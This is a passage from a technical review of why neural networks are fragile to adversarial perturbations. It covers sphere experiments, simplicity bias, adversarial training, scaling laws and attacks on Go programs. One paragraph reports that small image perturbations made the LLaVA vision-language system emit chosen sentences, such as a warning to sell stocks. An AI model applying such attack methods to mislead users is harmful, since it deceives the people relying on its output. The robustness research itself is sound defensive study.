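and assigns the input to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It is right on both spheres exactly when every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1.

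A typical input's length is spread evenly over the 500 coordinates, so the sum depends mostly on the average of the αᵢ, and errors in the individual values cancel out. Suppose half of them are 1.2 and the other half 0.4. All 500 are then outside the permitted range, but the network misclassifies fewer than one input in 10¹⁵. An attacker can fool it by shifting some of an inner input's length from the coordinates where αᵢ is 0.4 to those where it is 1.2. This takes a move of 0.26 along the sphere. If the attacker may leave the sphere, a perturbation of about 0.10 is enough, compared with 0.15 for the best classifier.

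When trained on 50 million fresh examples, the quadratic network learned a perfect solution. When trained on a fixed set of one million, it also made no errors on 20 million test inputs, but well over half of its αᵢ were outside the permitted range. Gilmer and colleagues also started training from a perfect solution. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. The logistic loss falls when scores on typical inputs rise, and this reduction can outweigh the added loss from a rare mistake.

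The quadratic network's errors came from a shortage of data. The ReLU network still made errors with the same 50 million examples, loss and optimiser, so the difference between the two came from the architecture. However, a ReLU network of this size may be unable to separate the spheres perfectly, since Gilmer and colleagues do not prove that it can. In that case, there was no perfect ReLU network for training to find. A network too small to separate the spheres perfectly can also be left with only rare errors. In 2,000 dimensions, a quadratic network with half the neurons it needed had an estimated error rate of only about one in a billion on the outer sphere, and a far lower rate on the inner one.

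Min and Vidal also changed only the architecture when they replaced the ReLU in a network trained on clustered data. They count both the architecture and the optimiser as part of the implicit bias. By that definition, the ReLU network's errors could be a case of implicit bias, but they would not be evidence against gradient descent in particular.

### Why a rare error is a nearby error

Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a classifier misclassifies an appreciable share of the inner sphere, most points on that sphere are close to an error. The errors are furthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically only about 0.045 from zero, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere therefore starts only about 0.10 (2.33 × 0.045) above the equator.

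For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ. For n = 500, this gives:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 0.31 |

Increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.20 therefore requires reducing the error rate by a factor of about 10,000. Gilmer and colleagues checked the formula on 60 networks of three architectures, with training sets ranging from 1,000 examples to unlimited data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance was close to the largest possible for that error rate.

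On this account, a network is fragile because it still makes errors, and the only way to make it more robust is to make it more accurate. This does not fully explain the fragility of the most accurate ReLU network. That network made no errors on 10 million points of the inner sphere, so its error rate there is probably below 3 in 10 million. Errors that rare could be 0.22 away on average, but the attack found them at 0.18.

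The account fits real images much less well. For the MNIST digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that contains 1% of the images and is 6.59 away from a typical image. They also trained an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, and its errors were only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits would allow errors about five times as far away at a similar error rate, so something other than that geometry must bring the network's errors closer.

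A robust classifier for the two spheres exists. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds one from distances between inputs, without relying on gradient descent to find its features. Two random points are about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere, and 1.64 if they are on different spheres. If the classifier links all inputs less than about 1.49 apart, an inner input is linked to the inner training examples and an outer input to none. Perturbations of up to 0.0375 do not change these links, so the classifier is nearly perfect even under attack.

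### Networks that use only the simplest feature

The spheres have only one feature that matters, the distance from the centre. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) instead trained networks on data with several features that predict the label equally well but differ in complexity.

In one of Shah and colleagues' datasets, the first of 50 coordinates is between 0.1 and 1 for positive inputs and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single threshold separates the classes. In each of the other 49 coordinates, the classes alternate in five slabs, and separating them takes four thresholds. They then rotate the data at random, so the features no longer line up with the network's input coordinates. In an image version, they put an MNIST zero above a photograph of a car, or an MNIST one above a photograph of a truck. Either the digit or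 the photograph is enough to identify the class, and the digit is the simpler feature.

To find out which features trained networks used, researchers shuffled chosen features across the test inputs so that those features no longer matched the labels. They then measured how well each network's scores still ranked positive inputs above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result fell to 0.5 when they shuffled the simplest feature but stayed at 1.0 when they shuffled all the complex features instead, which showed that the networks had ignored every feature but the simplest.

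How much robustness the network loses this way depends on how many features it ignores. Shah and colleagues prove the bias for networks with one hidden layer on a dataset with one simple and one complex feature. The first coordinate is 1 or −1, the second is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other, and the rest are noise. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an ℓ2 radius of 1, while one that uses both can reach 1.12. With 49 such complex coordinates, a classifier that uses them all along with the first could reach 3.6.

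Shah and colleagues also limited the simple feature to at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone. This is stronger evidence for an implicit bias than the sparse coding theorem, because a network that used the complex features would make fewer errors and could reach a lower training loss.

The bias appeared across several architectures and optimisers, so no single one explains it. Adversarial training and ensembles of networks did not remove it on these datasets. Because adversarial training can fail to find a robust network that exists, its failure does not show that there are none.

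These results date from 2020 and depend on data built from separate blocks. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that the earlier work relied on such artificial combinations because it had no general definition of a feature. They rigorously define simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer and show that these networks have it.

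### Photographs rebuilt with a robust network

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 to make it robust, then used it to build a new training set. For each training photograph, they adjusted an unrelated image until the robust network's last hidden layer gave almost the same output for both. They then assigned the photograph's label to the adjusted image. A new network trained on these images without adversarial training had substantial robust accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

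The method needs a robust network because an ordinary network's hidden layer responds to fragile features as well as robust ones, so matching its output would copy both into the new image. A robust network's hidden layer responds little to fragile features, so the new image gains the photograph's robust features but keeps the fragile features of the unrelated image, which carry no information about the label.

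This experiment changes only the training data. It shows that clean training can produce a fairly robust network from images of this kind if the fragile features no longer predict the label. It does not show why clean training uses the fragile features in real photographs, where both robust and fragile features predict the label, because removing the fragile ones would have the same effect under two different explanations. They may be needed for the highest accuracy, as Ilyas and colleagues argue, or they may be redundant but quicker to learn, as in the patch model of Li and Li.

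The result also doesn't show that clean data alone can produce robustness, because the robust network had already learned from perturbed examples which features to keep, and the new images contain that information.

### Finer labels on the same images

Changing the labels leaves every feature in the images. Li and colleagues used this to test their theorems on feature averaging and finer labels.

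One experiment used artificial data with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, five in each class, and 1,000 training examples. After 100 steps of gradient descent with two-class labels, each neuron's weights were almost equally aligned with all five centres of its class, whereas with ten labels each neuron was aligned with one centre. Neurons trained on two-class labels can therefore average the cluster centres of a class even far outside the proof's demanding conditions.

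They then changed one setting at a time:

- **Number of examples.** Averaging was still present with 10,000 and with 50,000 examples.
- **Cluster centres.** It persisted when the centres were slightly correlated and when their lengths ranged from 0.6 to 1.4 times the original.
- **Noise.** It also persisted when the signal was half or twice as strong relative to the noise.
- **Step size and starting weights.** They tried step sizes up to 0.01 and starting weights up to 0.001, and concluded that averaging requires small values of both.

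The last item is the most direct evidence about the algorithm in these experiments, because changing how gradient descent was run changed which solution it found while the data, labels and architecture stayed the same. The comparison covers only the directions of the weights, so it does not show that the networks without averaging were more robust. Larger starting weights can also leave random components that an attacker can exploit, as they do when inputs lie in a subspace.

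Adversarial training on the same data also separated the centres, but less completely than the ten finer labels did. It worked best with perturbations of length 40, close to the largest robust radius any classifier can have on these clusters, about 39. The averaged network's radius is about 17.5. Even with perturbations of length 40, the adversarially trained network was slightly less robust than the one trained on the finer labels.

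To test real images, Li and colleagues merged the first five CIFAR-10 classes into one class and the last five into another. They replaced the final layer of a pre-trained ResNet18 with a small two-layer network and trained only that network. They used the pre-trained layers' average output for each of the ten original classes as an approximate cluster centre. The trained weights again resembled averages of these centres when the network was trained with two labels, and mostly matched separate centres when it was trained with ten. A similar test on image features from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, gave the same pattern.

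They also trained ResNet18 networks from scratch, once with two labels and once with ten, and compared them on the same two-class task, which for MNIST was telling odd digits from even ones. On both datasets, the networks trained with ten labels were more robust to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

Each comparison used the same images and training method, and the architecture differed only in its outputs, so the gain in robustness came from the labels. But these labels are not enough to make networks robust on photographs, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks already learn from all ten labels and are still fragile. Feature averaging could continue within a class, for example among different kinds of dog, but the experiment does not test this.

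### Robust early layers, clean later layers

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for signs of their dense mixtures in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives their ResNet-34 results for two sizes of ℓ∞ attack, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Training | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0% (93.9%) | 0.0% (93.9%) |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 61.4% (82.3%) | 45.7% (71.6%) |
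| Adversarial, from clean-trained weights | 61.9% (83.9%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |

Adversarial training reached almost the same result from both starting points, so clean training had not led the network into a region it could not leave. These numbers are from 2020, and the robust network in Salvatore and colleagues' comparison does much better.

Adversarial training also kept most of what the neurons had learned from clean training, as the theory predicts. For most neurons, the cosine between the weights after clean training and after further adversarial training was about 0.8 or more, while the cosine with the random starting weights was at most about 0.2.

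They then tried to rebuild images and perturbations from as few of the robust network's features as possible. Perturbations that fool the clean-trained network needed many features, and those that fool the robust network needed fewer. This fits the idea that attacks on clean-trained networks exploit many directions, each by a small amount. The result does not show how the mixtures arose, because any process that left small dense components in the weights would produce the same pattern.

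Another experiment with ResNet-34 tested whether robust early layers are enough. Allen-Zhu and Li proceeded in three stages:

1. They trained the whole network adversarially for 50 passes through the data.
2. They froze the early layers, reset the later ones to random weights and trained these on clean images for 50 passes.
3. They trained the same later layers adversarially, until the network was as accurate and robust as after the first stage.

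After the second stage, robust accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations of length about 1 was 0%. The procedure was repeated with different numbers of the 31 convolutional layers frozen, up to 28.

The third stage shows that the later layers could be robust on top of the same frozen features. The images, architecture and optimiser were the same in both stages, so clean training produced the fragile later layers. But networks robust to this attack had a clean accuracy of only about 64%, so the robust later layers were probably much less accurate on clean images. The experiment therefore does not show that clean training produced fragile layers when equally accurate robust ones were available. It also used only one optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum and a small weight penalty, so it cannot separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the objective.

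The result seems to contradict that of Xing and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 stayed robust when they retrained its last layer on clean images. The number of retrained layers probably explains the difference. A single output layer can only reweight the features it receives, while several convolutional layers can combine them into new, fragile features. However, the two experiments used different networks and attacks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

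### Changing only the optimiser

The best way to isolate the optimiser's effect is to train the same network on the same data with two optimisers. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Rich and the Simple*, using the exact gradient of the population loss.

Their data have two informative coordinates and three Gaussian clusters. In one experiment, the negative cluster is centred at (−0.375, 0) and the two positive clusters at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The best boundary is bent because it has to pass between the negative cluster and each positive cluster. A two-layer ReLU network can represent such a boundary.

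Vasudeva and colleagues prove that gradient flow learns a straight boundary instead, which uses only the first coordinate. For sign gradient descent, which is Adam without its running averages, they prove that the boundary is bent. Both proofs replace the logistic loss with a linear one, −y·f(x), and keep the output weights fixed. The distances from the cluster centres to these boundaries are:

| Boundary | From the positive centres | From the negative centre |
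|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 0.225 | 0.375 |
| Sign gradient descent | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Largest possible margin | 0.335 | 0.335 |

Changing the optimiser alone therefore raises the smallest distance from 0.225 to 0.31. Here the algorithm leaves the network less robust than it could be, even with unlimited clean data. The loss is only about a third, though, which is too small to explain why tiny perturbations fool image classifiers.

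The difference comes from how each method handles the second coordinate. A positive neuron whose weights point slightly upwards fires on a little more of the upper positive cluster than of the lower one. The two clusters' contributions to the second coordinate nearly cancel, leaving a small upward push. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so the first weight soon dominates. The neuron then fires almost equally on both clusters, which weakens the push further. Sign gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount, however small the push is, so the neuron ends up pointing at 45 degrees.

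Vasudeva and colleagues also compared the optimisers on images. In one experiment, they trained a two-layer network on MNIST digits with a red or green patch in the corner whose colour matched the label, then reversed the colours for testing. The network classified 66.6% of the test images correctly when trained with stochastic gradient descent and 86% when trained with Adam.

One study repeated the stacked-image experiment of Shah and colleagues with a digit that matched the label in only 95% of the training images. The test images were divided into four groups by digit and photograph. Accuracy on the worst group was 0.8% with stochastic gradient descent and 14.2% with Adam. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.0% and 84.7%, so the Adam-trained network had learned more about the photographs than its original predictions showed.

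Shah and colleagues found the simplicity bias with several optimisers. The later results suggest that Adam weakens but does not remove it, since 14.2% is still far below chance. These image tests all replaced or reversed a whole feature and did not use adversarial perturbations. A network that uses more features can do better on such tests and still fail when every feature changes slightly.

Adam's equal treatment of strong and weak gradients can also reduce robustness. In the linear example with 101 coordinates, it lowers the ℓ∞ radius. Vasudeva and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues, which found that models trained with Adam can be less or more robust than those trained with gradient descent, depending on whether the low or the high frequencies in the data contain added noise. The ReLU network that Gilmer and colleagues trained with Adam on 50 million points still had errors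 close to most of its inputs.

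## Observations of models trained on very large clean datasets

The clean-trained CIFAR-10 network of Carmon and colleagues, which had no robustness, was trained on 550,000 images. CLIP, an OpenAI model with one encoder for images and one for text, was trained on 400 million captioned pictures, more than 700 times as many. Training makes the encoders' outputs more similar for a picture and its caption, and less similar for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with short descriptions such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest match.

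### CLIP under attack

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP with a strong gradient-based method that may change each colour value by up to 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. CLIP classifies 76.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. Under attack, it classified none of a random sample of 1,000 correctly, so its true robust accuracy is very probably below 0.3%. Its accuracy under attack was also 0% on all 14 other image collections they tested.

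The paper's comparison includes three networks trained on perturbed images. Two were made with TeCoA and FARE, methods that briefly continue training the finished CLIP image encoder on perturbed ImageNet photographs. The third, ΔCLIP, is the paper's own model and was trained on perturbed images from the start.

| Network | Training of the image encoder | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
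|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Clean, 400 million pairs | 76.6% | 0% |
| FARE | CLIP, then adversarial on ImageNet | 70.8% | 35.4% |
| TeCoA | CLIP, then adversarial on ImageNet | 74.9% | 42.5% |
| ΔCLIP | Adversarial, over a billion pairs | 74.8% | 60.0% |

The TeCoA and FARE rows come closest to isolating the effect of the training objective. A short period of adversarial training on ImageNet's training set, which has about 1.2 million images, or 0.3% of the number CLIP had already seen, raised robust accuracy above zero. Clean training on 400 million pairs had left it at zero, so the extra images cannot explain the improvement.

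These two methods improve robustness but reduce clean accuracy. TeCoA uses the ImageNet labels, which helps it on ImageNet. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions, its clean accuracy is 39.6%, compared with 68.9% for the original CLIP model. FARE, which uses no labels, falls to 43.9%.

ΔCLIP is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists. It is only 1.8 percentage points less accurate than CLIP on clean ImageNet photographs. On clean photographs of cars, its accuracy is 91.7%, compared with 79.4% for CLIP, and it still classifies 88.0% correctly under attack. On satellite images, its accuracy is only 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack, while CLIP's clean accuracy is 61.4%.

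But ΔCLIP also has roughly twice as many parameters as CLIP, and it was trained on different pictures, with partly machine-written captions and an additional captioning loss. The comparison doesn't include a clean-trained network of the same size as ΔCLIP, trained on the same image-caption pairs. Such a network would probably beat CLIP's 76.6%, so training for robustness likely lowers accuracy by more than 1.8 points.

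A score of zero can also hide a small improvement. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network trained on clean data kept 57.86% accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255, 8.94% at 2/255 and 0.14% at 4/255. If training on 400 million pictures had doubled the perturbation size a network can withstand, a test at 4/255 might barely detect it. The zero scores of models trained at this scale therefore rule out a large gain in robustness from clean data, but not a small one.

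### Fragile encoders inside larger systems

Many systems that answer questions about pictures use CLIP's image encoder, including LLaVA, which passes the encoder's output to a language model. With the ordinary encoder, LLaVA's accuracy on a standard set of such questions falls from 71.5% to 0.3% under perturbations of 4/255. With ΔCLIP's encoder, it falls from 74.8% to 59.6%. Wang and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA with the ordinary encoder produce six particular sentences, including a warning to sell one's stocks, and succeeded on every picture they tried.

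Adversarial training of the combined system does not fix an ordinary encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, 2026) found that it worsened both clean and robust performance, and Wang and colleagues report that their attempt broke the model completely. When Malik and colleagues started from a robust encoder, the same training raised accuracy under attack by 4.3 points on average. CLIP's encoder can become robust when the training acts on it directly, as in TeCoA. In LLaVA, most of the learning takes place in later parts of the system, which can probably do little to correct a signal the encoder has already distorted.

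Large and varied data do help robustness when the training is adversarial. Malik and colleagues took several robust encoders, fitted a linear map from each one's output to CLIP's, and attacked the result at 1/255 on a range of datasets. Encoders adversarially trained on web-scale image-text data stayed robust across a much wider range of datasets than those adversarially trained on ImageNet alone. Again, the encoders trained on web-scale data were also larger.

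### Weaker tests give a more favourable picture

Clean-trained models seem to become steadily more robust with scale when tested with other kinds of attack. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks included coloured masks, shifts in hue and brightness, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. None of these attacks uses the network's gradients, and many of the changes are plainly visible.

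The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images that a network gets wrong after the attack alters them. It fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data, or about 13 points over the whole range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images.

However, the models with more data also tended to be bigger. With model size included in the fit, a tenfold increase in data lowers the success rate by only 0.46 points, or about 2 points over the whole range, while a tenfold increase in parameters lowers it by 12.5 points. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, learned from 142 million carefully selected images, less than 1% of the largest training set.

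The 36 models include OpenAI's CLIP. The image-text models as a group resisted these attacks on roughly 72% of the images, but a closely related version of CLIP resists none of the small gradient-based perturbations. The trend therefore provides little evidence about robustness to adversarial perturbations, and Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work.

A fragile model can also look robust when the attacker lacks information. Malik and colleagues applied strong random transformations to each picture before an ordinary model processed it. Performance under attack rose from near zero to about the level of the robust models, but the attacker did not know about the transformations. An attacker who knew about them could average over them when choosing the perturbation, which might shrink or eliminate the gain.

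### How adversarial training scales

With an adversarial objective, more data clearly raise robust accuracy, although progress is slow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images from generative models. For N parameters and D images of perfect quality, they fitted the loss with

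L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Lower-quality images increase both B and E, so unlimited poor images would leave a higher loss than unlimited good ones.

According to the fit, the best use of extra computation is to increase network size N and dataset size D at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, each should be about three times as large. Following this rule, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 500 million samples. It reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, which was a record at the time.

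The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat over 10²¹ for the record network, so each tenfold increase in computation would add less than two percentage points on average. This prediction is a long extrapolation, because the formula was fitted to results from at most 100 million images, and the generators that made them imitate a small set of real photographs.

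Part of the remaining error may be impossible to remove. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. They and GPT-4 could not reliably recognise the original class in 727 of them, because the perturbation had blurred the object or turned it into something else. The team estimates human accuracy on the whole set at about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling, assuming that people would recognise all the images the network got right. This limit doesn't explain why clean-trained networks score 0%, because much higher accuracy is still possible.

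Comparing published results roughly separates the effect of the objective from that of the data. Like Allen-Zhu and Li in their CIFAR-10 experiment, Hou and Liu changed only the objective. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 0% to 43%, while clean accuracy fell from 95% to 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached a record robust accuracy 31 points higher by combining vastly more data, a larger network and better training methods, though they measured it with a slightly stronger attack.

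Clean accuracy also recovers, from 84% to almost 94%. A shortage of data and network capacity therefore seems to explain much of the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

Larger models also seem easier to make robust in text classification. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training a spam classifier needs before a gradient-guided search over tokens fools it at most 10% of the time, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. Larger classifiers needed less extra computation relative to their original training. No classifier reached the target when the adversarial training used a weaker attack based on random tokens.

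### What failure at scale leaves undecided

CLIP's 400 million training pictures are still far from the unlimited data that the theorems assume. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked takes pictures with 338,688 colour values, so it saw about 1,200 pictures per input dimension. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained on two spheres saw 100,000 examples per dimension. The comparison is crude because real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of colour values suggests.

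Salvatore and colleagues found oversized class regions in a CIFAR-10 network and also in CLIP, despite CLIP's far larger training set. They searched for inputs that a CLIP encoder matches to a caption about twice as strongly as it matches typical photographs to that caption. These inputs spread over more than 135,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions, while real photographs of one kind vary in about 20. The number was nearly the same for a caption of meaningless letters.

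They argue that such huge regions explain adversarial perturbations, because every image must lie close to every region. Their simplified model supports only part of this argument. For images of CIFAR-10 size, a random point has an ℓ2 distance of about 22 from a low-dimensional region and about 7 from one that spans every dimension. Even 7 is four times the length of an 8/255 perturbation, so some other factor must bring the boundary closer.

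CLIP's failure fits both the implicit-bias account and the fragile-features account. Telling them apart requires a robust network with the same clean accuracy, and ΔCLIP is close to such a network but does not fully qualify. A more decisive experiment would be to train one architecture on the same pairs with and without perturbations, at several dataset sizes, and measure robust accuracy at 1/255 and below as well as at 4/255.

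### Go programs and self-play

Training data for board games come closer to being unlimited. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learns mainly by playing against itself, so its developers can produce new training games for as long as they have the computing power.

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues published *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained a program purely to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. It does not play Go well in general. Its main strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround the ring, which KataGo treats as safe until it is too late. The same attack beat other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

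Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They examined a version of KataGo with extra training on hand-made positions containing ring-shaped groups of stones, put another version through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and replaced the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with new variants of the ring attack.

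These results fit the idea that more ordinary data do not make a model robust, but self-play differs from image classification. An image classifier's data come from a fixed distribution, whereas KataGo's own moves determine which positions it sees. If it does not tend to build such rings in self-play, a billion more games may contain hardly any. The training signal also comes partly from KataGo's own evaluations of positions, so a blind spot shared by both sides can go uncorrected. Such a gap in the data could explain the weakness even if gradient descent did not prefer a fragile solution over a robust one.

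An attack on an image classifier changes each pixel value only slightly, whereas KataGo's opponent plays legal moves through a whole game and can reach positions very unlike those in training. A perfect strategy for Go exists in principle, but nobody knows whether a network of KataGo's size could represent it.

The vision transformer's defeat suggests that the convolutional architecture is not the only cause of the vulnerability. But all the versions that Tseng and colleagues attacked were trained by gradient descent on self-play games, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the games.
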